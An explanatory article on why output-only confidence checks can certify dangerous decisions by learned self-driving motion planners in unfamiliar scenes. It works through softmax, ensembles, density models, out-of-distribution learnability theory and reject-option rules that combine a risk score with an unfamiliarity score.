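# Overconfident driving planners in unfamiliar scenes: why checking only the output can pass a dangerous decision

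## How a learned planner chooses a path, and what a confidence check sees

A motion planner is the part of a self-driving system that chooses the vehicle's path for the next few seconds. Classical planners use rules and cost functions that engineers write and tune by hand, while many newer planners are neural networks that learn from recordings of human driving. *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments*, a survey by Shen, Gupta and colleagues (2026), lists speed and compactness as strengths of networks that go straight from observations to motion, and limited generalization and weak safety guarantees among their drawbacks. Such a network will eventually encounter a kind of scene that its recordings do not contain. It will still output a path, along with a number that looks like confidence. A runtime check that reads only this number may certify the path as safe.

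Suppose a car has to turn left across oncoming traffic at a junction with a green light but no green arrow. Traffic engineers call this turn unprotected because no signal holds the oncoming cars back, so the turning car must yield to them. The car's planner never met such a turn in training. In *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026) write that the signal must permit the turn, the gap in the oncoming traffic must be large enough, and nobody may be on the crosswalk in the car's path. They give the turn the highest safety load of the 21 driving behaviours in their taxonomy. That ranking is an engineering judgement, not a crash statistic, but it is plausible, and a Cruise robotaxi crashed during an unprotected left turn in San Francisco in 2022. The example comes from *REDOUBT*, a 2025 paper on safety checks for planners by Wang, Zhou and colleagues.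 They left unprotected turns out of the training data and then observed how the planner handled one.

### From the scene to a chosen path

The planner's encoder starts by turning the scene into a vector, a long list of numbers. Wang, Zhou and colleagues write the scene as

$$x = \{E_E, E_A, E_O, E_M\}$$

where $E_E$ is the state of the car itself, $E_A$ the states of moving road users, $E_O$ the static objects and $E_M$ the map. At the junction these are the car's position and speed, the oncoming cars and any pedestrians, the parked vehicles and cones, and the lanes and crosswalks. PlanTF, a planner that Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*, built as an open baseline, also takes in the traffic lights, the speed limits and the planned route. It sees up to two seconds of the other road users' past motion and outputs a trajectory for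 the next eight seconds.

A decoder then turns the vector into several candidate trajectories, each with a probability $p_i$. For the left turn, one candidate might go at once, another might creep forward and wait, and a third might swing wide. The planner selects the candidate with the highest probability, subject to traffic constraints. Some planners add further steps. *Learning to Drive by Imitating Surrounding Vehicles* (2025) describes how PLUTO simulates the candidates forward, rates them for comfort, traffic rules and time to collision, and combines those ratings with the network's confidence. Cheng and colleagues left such steps out of PlanTF to measure the network alone.

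The probabilities usually come from a function called softmax. The network gives each candidate a raw score $s_i$, and softmax converts the scores into shares of a whole:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

If the three candidates at the junction score 4, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 94%, 5% and 2% (the sum exceeds 100% because of rounding). Scores of −6, −9 and −10 give the same percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The 94% therefore measures how far "go at once" leads the other two candidates, and it would be just as high if all three were terrible. The list also has no entry for "none of these", so some candidate ranks first in every scene.

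The meaning of the scores depends on how the planner was trained. These planners are mostly trained by imitation learning, in which the network learns to reproduce what a human driver did. *Validity Learning on Failures* (2024) describes a typical method. For each recorded scene, a rule finds the candidate $\tau$ nearest to the human's actual path, and the training loss is $-\log P(\tau)$. The loss is about 0.06 if the network gave that candidate a probability of 94%, and about 3 if it gave it 5%. Training adjusts the network to reduce the loss over the whole dataset.

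So the probability estimates which candidate most resembles human driving in scenes like the recorded ones. This loss has no term for collisions, and the recordings contain few to learn from. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024) instructed their drivers to drive safely when collecting the widely used nuPlan dataset, which they describe in *Towards learning-based planning*. If the recordings lack a type of scene, no example has corrected the network's scores for it, and those scores are a by-product of fitting the network to other scenes. A planner trained on many left turns on a green arrow, where going at once is right, could well put 94% on going at once here.

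### Recorded drives and simulated ones

A driving system also has to predict what other road users will do. A prediction network produces much the same kind of output as a planner, several possible paths with probabilities, but a safety check that works for one may not work for the other. A forecast of an oncoming car's path does not affect that car, so researchers can score the forecast against a recording of what happened. But if the turning car follows its plan and edges into the junction, the oncoming driver may brake, and a second later the planner has to handle a scene that no recording contains. Wang, Zhou and colleagues argue that checks built for prediction could therefore certify a planned trajectory that ends in a collision or off the road.

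The same difference separates two ways of testing a planner. An open-loop test keeps the car on its recorded path and compares the plan with what the human driver did. In a closed-loop test, the plan moves the simulated car, so each decision affects the situation the planner faces next. nuPlan, which holds 1,282 hours of driving from four cities and includes a simulator, supports both, with two closed-loop modes. In non-reactive mode, other road users replay their recorded motion whatever the car does. In reactive mode, other vehicles follow a simple car-following rule, the Intelligent Driver Model, and can brake for the car, while pedestrians and cyclists still replay the recording. The open-loop score measures only closeness to the human's trajectory. The closed-loop score covers progress, comfort and time to collision, among other things, and an at-fault collision or a departure from the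 drivable area can reduce it to zero for the whole scenario. Most planner experiments on this dataset use "violation" to mean either of those two events.

Open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners in opposite order. In the baseline results of Karnchanachari and colleagues, the learned planner UrbanDriver scored 0.90 in open-loop testing and 0.67 in reactive closed-loop simulation, while a simple rule-based planner built on the Intelligent Driver Model scored 0.30 in open-loop testing and 0.76 in the reactive simulation. The rule-based planner may have had an advantage in reactive mode because the simulated traffic used the same model, but it also scored higher in non-reactive mode, by 0.73 to 0.68.

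One reason is that errors compound. A planner that drifts slightly from the human's path reaches a state that is a little rarer in its training data, makes a slightly larger error there, and drifts further. A car can therefore get into unfamiliar territory from an ordinary scene. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces this problem through the history of imitation learning and notes that giving planners route commands such as "turn left" did not remove it.

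Another reason is that imitation rewards shortcuts. Cheng and colleagues compared two versions of their network, one given the car's past motion in addition to its surroundings and one given only the car's current position and heading. The version with past motion had a higher open-loop score (90 versus 81 out of 100) but a lower non-reactive closed-loop score (61 versus 86). They attribute this to the network extrapolating the car's past motion without learning the reasons behind it. Extrapolation matches recordings well because a moving car mostly keeps moving, but it is a poor way to decide whether to enter a junction.

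How well an open-loop score predicts closed-loop driving depends on what the score measures. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gathers published results for planners with both kinds of score. Across seven planners, distance from the recorded path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with closed-loop driving quality. Less error went with better driving, as expected, but seven planners are too few to distinguish this result from chance. An open-loop score that checks for collisions, road departures and progress had a much stronger correlation of 0.90 across eight planners. It still ranked some planners differently from the closed-loop test. For example, a very cautious planner came third on the open-loop score but fifth in closed-loop driving, where slow driving loses points. The exact figures are uncertain because the samples are so small, but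 the gap between the two measures is wide.

### Unpredictable traffic and missing data

A planner at the junction can be uncertain for two reasons. The oncoming driver may or may not slow down, and no amount of training can settle that in advance. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. The planner may also lack any experience of unprotected turns, which is epistemic uncertainty and can be fixed with more data. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin flip and the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili might put 50% on each answer in both cases, but a dictionary resolves only the second.

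Whether uncertainty counts as randomness or missing knowledge depends on the information available. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding an input can make something that seemed random predictable. For example, a planner that could read an oncoming car's indicator would be better able to predict whether the car will turn.

A single set of probabilities does not distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty. An even split between "go" and "wait" may only reflect that sensible human drivers do both, which is harmless. A 94% share for "go" may come from thousands of similar turns or from none. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use an example from weather forecasting: a forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can give 20% as a best guess from hardly any data. They concede that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who has to decide immediately. It does matter when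 the decision can wait, as it usually can at a junction, where the car may hold its position or ask a human to take over. A good check should trigger those responses.

### Four combinations of scene and decision

An output-only check uses only the candidate probabilities. It may take the largest one or compute their entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$, which is low when one candidate dominates and high when the probabilities are even. With natural logarithms, the three candidates above have an entropy of 0.27, and the maximum for three candidates is 1.10, so a check that flags high entropy would not flag this decision. An input check ignores the decision and measures how far the scene is from the training scenes, for instance by comparing encoder vectors. Wang, Zhou and colleagues distinguish four cases by whether the planner is confident and whether the scene is familiar, and give an example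 of each from nuPlan.

| | Confident decision | Unconfident decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar scene** | Driving straight through an intersection. Both checks pass it. | A left turn in dense traffic. The input check misses it. |
| **Unfamiliar scene** | An unprotected turn across traffic. The output-only check misses it. | Driving through a drop-off area without stopping. Both checks raise an alarm. |

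In the dense left turn, the planner hit another vehicle even though it had trained on that type of scene. In the drop-off area, the planned path drifted out of the drivable area. Wang, Zhou and colleagues treat only the top-left case as safe. For the unprotected turn, "unsafe" means that the check should not certify the decision, even though the car may well complete the turn undamaged.

The top-left label is only a working rule, because a planner can be confident and wrong in a familiar scene, and then both checks miss the error.

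*REDOUBT* also uses the word "certain" in two senses. In the four cases, it describes a confident decision. In the tally behind the paper's main result, a 90.5% recall of potentially unsafe cases, it means that the drive ended without a violation. A confident turn in an unfamiliar scene that ends in a crash, the worst case, is therefore "certain" in the first sense and "uncertain" in the second.

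### How to read a detector's scores

Most of the experiments on such checks report two numbers. One is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen bad case a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Suppose a risk detector scores three drives that ended in a violation at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean drives at 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The drive with the violation scores higher in ten of the twelve possible pairs of one violation and one clean drive, so the AUROC is 10/12, or 83%. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

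FPR95 is the percentage of clean drives that set off a false alarm when the detector's threshold is set to catch 95% of violations, so lower is better. In a test with 20 violations and 200 clean drives, the threshold must be low enough to catch 19 of the violations. If 120 of the clean drives also score above it, FPR95 is 60%. On a real road, clean drives would outnumber violations by much more. With 10 violations in 10,000 drives, the same detector would catch nine or ten of them and raise about 6,000 false alarms.

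For scene detection, Wang, Zhou and colleagues reverse this and count familiar scenes as the cases to find. The threshold lets 95% of familiar scenes pass, and FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar scenes that also pass. An FPR95 of 60% on violations means that 60% of good drives trigger alarms, whereas the same figure on scenes means that 60% of unfamiliar scenes pass as familiar, with the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%.

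## What theory says a confidence score can and cannot show

An output-only check works if the planner's confidence drops where its decisions are bad. An input check works if unfamiliar scenes differ from familiar ones on the scale the check uses. Neither condition is guaranteed, but we can learn a good deal about both from theory before running a simulator. Most of this theory concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into classes such as "cat" or "truck". Much of it also applies to a planner that ranks a list of candidates with softmax, though driving scenes do not meet the conditions of every theorem.

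### How training produces confidence without evidence

If three candidates have scores of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives the top one a probability of 67%. Multiplying the scores by five, to 10, 5 and 0, raises that probability to 99% and lowers the entropy from 0.83 to 0.04, even though the ranking is the same and there is no new evidence. This happens because softmax is very sensitive to how far apart the scores are.

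Training tends to push the candidates' scores apart. If the human driver took the top candidate, the loss is 0.41 with the smaller scores and 0.007 with the larger ones. So once a network ranks the right candidate first throughout its training data, it can keep lowering its loss just by widening the gaps between scores. Where human drivers chose differently in similar scenes, widening the gaps too far raises the loss, because the loss is large whenever a confident ranking turns out wrong. This keeps confidence roughly in line with accuracy in familiar scenes. In unfamiliar scenes, the same weights compute the scores without any such correction.

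*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) explains that softmax rarely spreads probability evenly across classes on unfamiliar inputs, because it is a smoothed version of a function that assigns all the probability to one class. But the paper also reports that correctly classified inputs tend to have higher top probabilities than misclassified or unfamiliar ones. Confidence therefore gives some information about whether an input is unfamiliar, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a particular input is familiar or correctly classified.

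### The theorem on ReLU networks

For one large class of networks there is a proof that confidence does not fade with distance from the data. These networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, start from the known fact that such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides. Inside each region the scores are a simple linear function of the input,

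$$f(x) = Vx + a,$$

where the matrix $V$ and the vector $a$ are fixed for that region. Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Since there are only finitely many regions, the input ends up in one that stretches to infinity and stays there. From then on, the gap between the scores of candidates $k$ and $j$ is

$$\alpha\,[(Vx)_k - (Vx)_j] + (a_k - a_j).$$

Unless the term in square brackets is zero, the gap grows without limit as $\alpha$ grows, and softmax turns that growing gap into a probability that approaches 100%. By the theorem, this happens for some class in almost every direction if no region's $V$ has two identical rows.

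For example, suppose that in the outermost region each extra metre per second of an oncoming car's speed adds 0.3 to the score of "go" and 0.2 to the score of "wait" (both numbers are invented), and nothing else affects the scores. At 20 metres per second, "go" leads by 2 and gets a confidence of 88%. At 50 it gets 99.3%, and at 100 more than 99.99%. The planner's confidence is highest where it has no data, and in this example the decision it favours is wrong.

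The theorem applies poorly to driving because it needs inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues note that images do not qualify, because pixel values have a maximum. The positions and speeds in a traffic scene have practical limits too; no car approaches a junction at 100 metres per second. An unprotected left turn is also not far from the training data in the theorem's sense, because each number that describes it is ordinary and only the combination is new. The proof covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers, but not the attention layers central to a planner like PlanTF. The condition about identical rows matters much less, because a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it.

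For planners, the theory supports the more modest claim that nothing in the design of these networks makes confidence decline as inputs become stranger. Some other designs do have that property. Hein and colleagues show that in a radial basis function network, whose units respond only near stored training points, all scores shrink towards zero far from the data, and the probabilities approach an even split. Overconfidence far from the data therefore depends on the model and is not inherent to learning. For ReLU networks, they show that dividing all scores by a constant, a common way to reduce overconfidence, does not remove the problem, because a large enough $\alpha$ overcomes any constant. Refusing to answer when confidence is low fails for the same reason. Their remedy is to add noise images to the training and require the network to give even probabilities on them. This lowered confidence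 on noise and on unrelated picture collections, but someone has to choose the noise, and it is not obvious what noise would represent an unprotected turn.

More elaborate measures of uncertainty do not obviously help. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves that four common measures settle at fixed values as one input value grows without limit and the rest stay fixed. These are the largest softmax probability, the entropy, the variance of each class's probability across several networks, and the disagreement measure defined below. The proof requires that every input value has some effect on every score in the region where the input ends up. In the paper's two-dimensional demonstration, about 6% of the plotted points did not meet this condition.

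But a fixed value is not necessarily a confident one. Ulmer and Cinà show that a single network approaches full confidence as an input value grows, provided that the value affects each score differently. With several networks, the limit depends on whether they favour the same class. If they do not, the measured uncertainty may settle at a level high enough to raise an alarm. In the same demonstration, a set of networks whose training encouraged them to differ had fewer wide regions of constant uncertainty.

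### When two scenes produce the same output

The case against relying on outputs alone needs no theorem about distant inputs. Write the planner as a function $f$ that turns a scene $x$ into an output, and the check as a function $g$ of that output. If a familiar scene $x_1$ and an unfamiliar scene $x_2$ give the same output, then

$$f(x_1) = f(x_2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad g(f(x_1)) = g(f(x_2)),$$

whatever $g$ is. It may be a threshold, an entropy or a large neural network trained on millions of examples.

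A planner could give its three candidates the same scores, 94%, 5% and 2%, in 100 scenes, of which 90 are protected turns that end well and 10 are unprotected turns that end in a collision. An output-only check cannot distinguish these scenes, so it must pass all 100, stop all 100, or choose which to stop at random. If it stopped 10 at random, it would on average catch one of the 10 collisions and halt nine good turns.

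In practice, good and bad cases rarely produce exactly the same output, but the argument weakens only gradually as the outputs differ more. If the outputs mostly overlap, no check on them can separate good cases from bad ones well. Theory can't determine how much they overlap, so this has to be measured.

The argument also depends on what counts as output. A planner outputs the shapes of its paths as well as probabilities, and a check that examines those shapes may catch an impossibly sharp bend. It still cannot detect that a smooth left turn crosses the path of an oncoming car, because the shape of the turn does not include the other car's position.

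### What entropy, the energy score and ensembles add

Entropy adds little information beyond the largest probability. With two candidates, either measure can be calculated from the other. With three, entropy also reflects how the remaining probability is divided. For example, a split of 60%, 40% and 0% has an entropy of 0.67 nats, while a split of 60%, 20% and 20% has 0.95. This may help distinguish a choice between two sensible options from more general uncertainty. But both measures are calculated from the same probabilities, so neither can recover information that softmax discards.

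The energy score does recover something. Its usual definition is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_i e^{s_i},$$

and it uses the raw scores before softmax. It has nothing to do with the violation energy that later serves to estimate the risk of a path. The idea is that a familiar input should excite at least one high score, which makes the energy low. The scores 4, 1 and 0 have an energy of −4.07, while −6, −9 and −10 have an energy of 5.93, although softmax gives both sets the same percentages. If all candidates are terrible and the scores reflect that, the energy score can reveal it.

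The scores may not reflect how familiar a scene is. Adding 10 to all three scores changes the energy by 10 but leaves the imitation loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't constrain the general level of the scores, which instead results from the network's design and the course of training. The energy score can also be badly wrong for distant inputs. The linear formula for ReLU networks implies that if the top score rises along some direction, the energy falls without limit as the input moves farther that way, so the most distant inputs count as the most familiar.

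An ensemble, several planners trained separately on the same task, supplies information that no single planner's output contains. If one planner gives the same output for a familiar and an unfamiliar scene, another may not. A common measure of their disagreement, which statisticians call mutual information, is

$$D = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p^{(m)}),$$

where $H$ is entropy, $p^{(m)}$ are the probabilities from planner $m$, $M$ is the number of planners and $\bar p$ is their average. If two planners both give "go" and "wait" 50% each, the average has an entropy of 0.69, so does each planner, and the disagreement is zero. If one gives "go" 99% and the other gives "wait" 99%, the average is again even, but each planner alone has an entropy of only 0.06, and the disagreement is 0.64. So the measure separates a choice on which the planners agree that both options are sensible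 from a choice that the training data failed to settle.

Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. Planners that share a design and a set of recordings can easily share a wrong behavior, such as going immediately at any green light. Also, if each planner generates its own candidates, one planner's first candidate may have no counterpart in another's set, so the check has to compare the paths themselves.

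Li, Lu and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025). As a model trains on more and more familiar data, its parameters become certain and this kind of uncertainty vanishes. Unfamiliar inputs still exist, so disagreement cannot measure how unfamiliar an input is. Li, Lu and colleagues kept a trained network fixed, estimated the uncertainty of a final layer that sorted pictures into airplanes, dogs and trucks, and found that detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training data grew.

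The objection is only partly convincing, because it depends on enough data singling out one setting of the parameters. In a large network, many settings can fit the familiar scenes equally well and still differ elsewhere. Whole planners trained from different starting points might therefore still disagree about unprotected turns, no matter how many protected turns they learn from. An experiment that varies only the last layer cannot test this, but it does show that an ensemble with a shared encoder is a poor safeguard, because all its members work from the same description of the scene.

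### Density models that prefer foreign images

If outputs can mislead, a check can examine the scene itself. A density model learns from the recordings how probable each kind of input is, and the check flags inputs with low density. The idea is decades old, and low density seems close to what "unfamiliar" means.

A density model can assign higher probability to unfamiliar images than to images like those it was trained on. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on new CIFAR-10 photographs and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. In bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a more probable image, the CIFAR-10 photographs scored 3.46 and the house numbers 2.39. Each image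 has 3,072 values, so the average gap was about 3,300 bits per image. With a model trained on pictures of clothing, handwritten digits scored 1.83 and clothing 2.96. Two other types of density model behaved the same way. The effect did not occur in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher probability to the animals and vehicles.

One explanation is that the most probable point of a distribution need not be a typical one. In a bell curve with many dimensions, density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie in a thin shell some distance away. A check that flags only low densities would therefore pass a point at the centre, even though it is unlike the samples. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed flagging inputs whose density is either unusually high or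 unusually low. This detected the foreign images in several of the cases where the plain density check had failed.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) object in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that the typicality test cannot work when foreign and familiar inputs have similar densities. They also note that testing inputs in groups requires each group to be all familiar or all foreign, which is rarely realistic. A car gets many frames from the same scene, but successive frames are nearly identical, so they add much less evidence than the same number of independent frames would.

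Kirichenko and colleagues offer their own explanation, based on what the models learn. The models they studied predict a hidden part of an image from the rest, and the better the prediction, the higher the density. The easiest way to predict a pixel is to copy its neighbours, which works as well on digits as on clothing. The models could separate two collections of images when explicitly trained to, so they did not lack capacity, but ordinary training does not require it. Detection improved when the researchers restricted the networks inside the model, and also when they trained it on features that another network had extracted from the images.

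A planner that receives lists of positions and speeds has no neighbouring pixels to copy, but it could plausibly have a similar weakness. Most road users in any scene move smoothly along lanes, so a density model could score well by describing that motion accurately while giving almost no weight to whether oncoming traffic has to yield.

### Why a perfect density model would not be enough

Better models cannot fully repair this. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, imagine a model that gives the true density of the data exactly, and show that its verdicts still depend on the units in which someone wrote down the input. If an invertible function $f$ re-expresses the input, the density changes as follows:

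$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

With several input variables, a determinant replaces the derivative. Suppose the distance to the nearest oncoming car has a density of 0.02 per metre at 5 metres and 0.01 per metre at 50 metres, so 5 metres is the more "normal" distance. If an engineer records the logarithm of the distance instead, the formula multiplies each density by the distance, which gives 0.1 and 0.5. Now 50 metres is more "normal" by a factor of five, although nothing on the road has changed.

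Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of representation can produce almost any ranking of inputs by density. Density checks may still work well when engineers have good reasons for the representation they choose, such as the units. But which inputs are flagged then depends partly on that choice, and more data will not show whether it was right.

A ratio of two densities avoids the problem, because the factor $|f'(x)|$ cancels. The ratio measures how much more probable a scene is among unfamiliar scenes than among the recordings. Li and colleagues give a simple example in which the ratio and the familiar density alone lead to different results. Familiar values follow a bell curve around 0 and foreign values one around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The familiar density is the same at −2 and at 2, so a density check treats them alike. But a value of 2 is about seven times as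 probable under the foreign curve as under the familiar one, while −2 is about 400 times as probable under the familiar curve. To compute the ratio, however, someone must first specify the foreign curve.

### Encoders that drop the telling feature

Many input checks compare encoder vectors rather than raw scenes because the encoder leaves out much irrelevant detail. But, as with identical outputs, no check on the vector can tell a familiar scene from an unfamiliar one if the encoder turns both into the same vector. Checks on the candidate probabilities can't either, since the network computes those probabilities from the vector.

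This can happen because an encoder learns only the distinctions that reduce its training loss. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tried to detect dogs as foreign. They used the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector lies from the nearest class average, relative to the spread of the training vectors in each direction. The AUROC was 54%, barely better than guessing. The network had not been trained to distinguish cats from dogs, and their vectors overlapped heavily. Similarly, if every left turn in a planner's recordings has a green arrow, the arrow never helps to predict what the driver does. The encoder can then drop it without increasing the loss, even though the missing arrow is what makes the new junction dangerous.

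To measure the overlap, Li and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on both familiar and foreign vectors, although no real detector could have the foreign ones to train on. Even with the largest network they tested, pre-trained on internet-scale data, this classifier fell more than five percentage points short of a perfect AUROC on a difficult set of foreign images. They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one misses, and earlier layers of the network may preserve details that the last one drops. A check on the raw scene avoids the information loss in the encoder, but it has to handle all the irrelevant detail.

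Irrelevant detail makes unfamiliar scenes harder to detect even when the model retains the feature that distinguishes them. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions in which a particular unfamiliar dataset differed most from the familiar data, the Mahalanobis AUROC rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that helped detect one unfamiliar dataset made others harder to detect. Choosing the right directions therefore requires knowing in advance what kind of unfamiliar scene will appear.

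### Can anyone learn to detect the unknown?

Learning theory describes this last difficulty in general terms. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, defines detection as learnable if some method, trained only on familiar data, approaches the performance of the best available detector as the data grow. The same method must do this for every combination of familiar and foreign data under consideration.

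They show that, without restrictions, no method can learn the best detector from the recordings in every case. Suppose all recorded turns used gaps of 4 to 10 seconds in the oncoming traffic. In one city, the unfamiliar scenes all have shorter gaps, so the best detector accepts everything from 4 to 10 seconds. In another, the unfamiliar scenes are numerous and all have gaps of 8 to 10 seconds, so the best detector rejects that range. Because the recordings are the same for both cities, any method will produce the same detector for both, and it must fall short in at least one.

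Familiar and unfamiliar scenes overlap in the second city, but Fang and colleagues find impossibility results even without overlap. For fully connected networks, detection without overlap is learnable only if there are finitely many possible inputs. Digital recordings technically meet that condition, but the number of possible scenes is so vast that this offers little practical reassurance. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

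Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more hopeful. They confirm that a lack of overlap between familiar and foreign inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, even when the method may take as many samples as each case requires. But if every foreign input lies more than some known distance $\tau$ from all familiar ones, a method can learn detection by accepting an input only if it lies within $\tau$ of a recorded example. The accepted zone never includes a foreign input, and with enough recordings it covers nearly all familiar ones. Detection is also learnable if the distributions do not overlap and are sufficiently smooth. They suggest that detectors do well on standard tests because the test data have such properties.

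Whether traffic has them depends on how one measures distance. An unprotected and a protected turn may differ only in the entry that records the arrow. On a scale that adds up differences in all positions and speeds, that difference is tiny. A value of $\tau$ small enough to separate the two turns might then require a recorded example close to every ordinary variation in traffic, and the number of examples needed grows very quickly with the number of variables. The positive theorem is correct, but the difficulty then lies in choosing the scale, as Le Lan and Dinh also found.

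### Do common detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues conclude from results like these that the whole practice of detecting foreign inputs with a network trained only on familiar classes is misconceived. Checking the outputs shows whether the network is unsure which label to assign, and checking the vectors shows whether the input produces unusual features, but neither shows whether the input comes from a different source.

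They found that output-based scores can both reject familiar images and accept foreign ones. Photographs containing several objects produced high uncertainty even though they came from the same collection as the training images, and output-based scores separated them from foreign images with an AUROC of only about 60%. A familiar driving scene where sensible people might either go or wait would also produce high uncertainty. They also tested 14 image networks with thresholds that let 95% of familiar images pass. On average, more than 60% of foreign images passed too, and this average includes checks based on entropy and on the energy score.

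The usual remedies did not fix the approach. Combining output and feature scores helped with only some networks and collections. Training a network to be uncertain on a set of foreign images improved detection of most new objects, but it lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered versions of familiar objects, which a useful network should recognize. A planner trained this way would hesitate more in rain or at an oddly painted junction that it could have handled. Adding an explicit class for "anything else" worked only when the foreign examples in training resembled those in the test. A network trained with cups and skyscrapers as the foreign examples could recognize bottles as foreign but not hamsters. Li and colleagues mention autonomous driving as a field where unfamiliar inputs are different every time.

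*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) offers a partial reply. It accepts the argument about the question but finds that one widely used benchmark wrongly counted a class from the training data as foreign. Correcting the protocol raised the AUROC from 33% to 91%. An AUROC below 50% means that the detector tended to rank "foreign" inputs as more familiar than familiar ones, which is reasonable if the network had trained on some of them. Part of the poor record of detectors may therefore reflect bad tests, although this correction concerns only one benchmark and does not affect the examples of Li and colleagues.

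Detecting whether an input comes from a foreign source may also be the wrong goal. One of Li and colleagues' language tests used a model with 96% accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another, and over 90% of the sentence pairs from a foreign collection called SNLI passed as familiar. But SNLI poses the same task with the same three possible answers, so the model's confidence may well have been justified. Li and colleagues warn against confusing the detection of a change with the ability to cope with it. A car's safety check is meant to stop bad decisions, not to identify where a scene came from. Checking whether the planner is unsure or whether the scene is unusual could help with that, even though neither is the same as checking whether the scene is foreign.

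### Why the best rule for refusing combines two scores

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) works out what rule an ideal system would use to decide between answering and refusing, given complete information about both familiar and foreign inputs. The paper covers classification, but one can read "answer" as driving the chosen path and "refuse" as stopping or handing over to a human.

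Let $\pi$ be the share of unfamiliar scenes. Let $r(x)$ be the expected loss from acting in scene $x$ if it is familiar, and let $g(x) = p_O(x)/p_I(x)$ be the ratio of the scene's density among unfamiliar scenes to its density among familiar ones. Stopping in a familiar scene costs $\varepsilon_1$, acting in an unfamiliar one costs $\varepsilon_2$, and stopping in an unfamiliar one costs $\varepsilon_3$, which is less than $\varepsilon_2$. Apart from a common factor, the expected costs at scene $x$ are

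$$\text{act:}\;\; r(x) + \tfrac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x)\,\varepsilon_2 \qquad\qquad \text{stop:}\;\; \varepsilon_1 + \tfrac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x)\,\varepsilon_3$$

Acting is cheaper whenever

$$r(x) + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3)\,\tfrac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) < \varepsilon_1.$$

The left-hand side is a weighted sum of two scores, one for the risk of the decision and one for the unfamiliarity of the scene.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a crash costs 100 and a needless stop costs 1. Suppose also that one scene in 100 is unfamiliar, and that in such a scene acting costs 21 on average and stopping costs 1. Under the rule, the weight on $g$ is then about 0.2, and the car should stop when the sum exceeds 1.

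| Scene | Risk $r$ | Ratio $g$ | Sum | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through a familiar intersection | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Act |
| Familiar left turn in dense traffic | 2 | 0.1 | 2.0 | Stop |
| Unprotected turn, unfamiliar | 0.2 | 10 | 2.2 | Stop |
| Slightly risky turn in a slightly odd scene | 0.6 | 3 | 1.2 | Stop |

A check on risk alone would pass the unprotected turn, and a check on unfamiliarity alone would pass the dense left turn. For the turn in the last row, risk and unfamiliarity each contribute 0.6, so each is below the limit of 1 but their sum exceeds it. The four-case scheme of Wang, Zhou and colleagues certifies a decision if it passes two separate checks, so with a limit of 1 on each contribution it would pass this turn. Under the assumptions of Franc and colleagues, adding the scores is better than applying separate limits.

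Franc and colleagues also consider a designer who, instead of assigning a penalty to every outcome, sets a minimum share of familiar inputs to accept and a maximum share of foreign ones. The best rule still compares a weighted sum, $r(x) + \mu g(x)$, with a threshold, and only the weight $\mu$ and the threshold change. The same holds if the designer limits the share of foreign inputs among those accepted.

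They illustrate the gain with artificial data for which the true risk and density ratio are known. The rule had to accept at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of foreign ones. The density ratio alone met these targets with an error rate of 15.7% on the familiar inputs it accepted. A weighted sum of the two, with a well-chosen weight, reduced this to 13.3%. The risk score alone could not meet the targets, even though it was the perfect detector of mistakes on familiar inputs.

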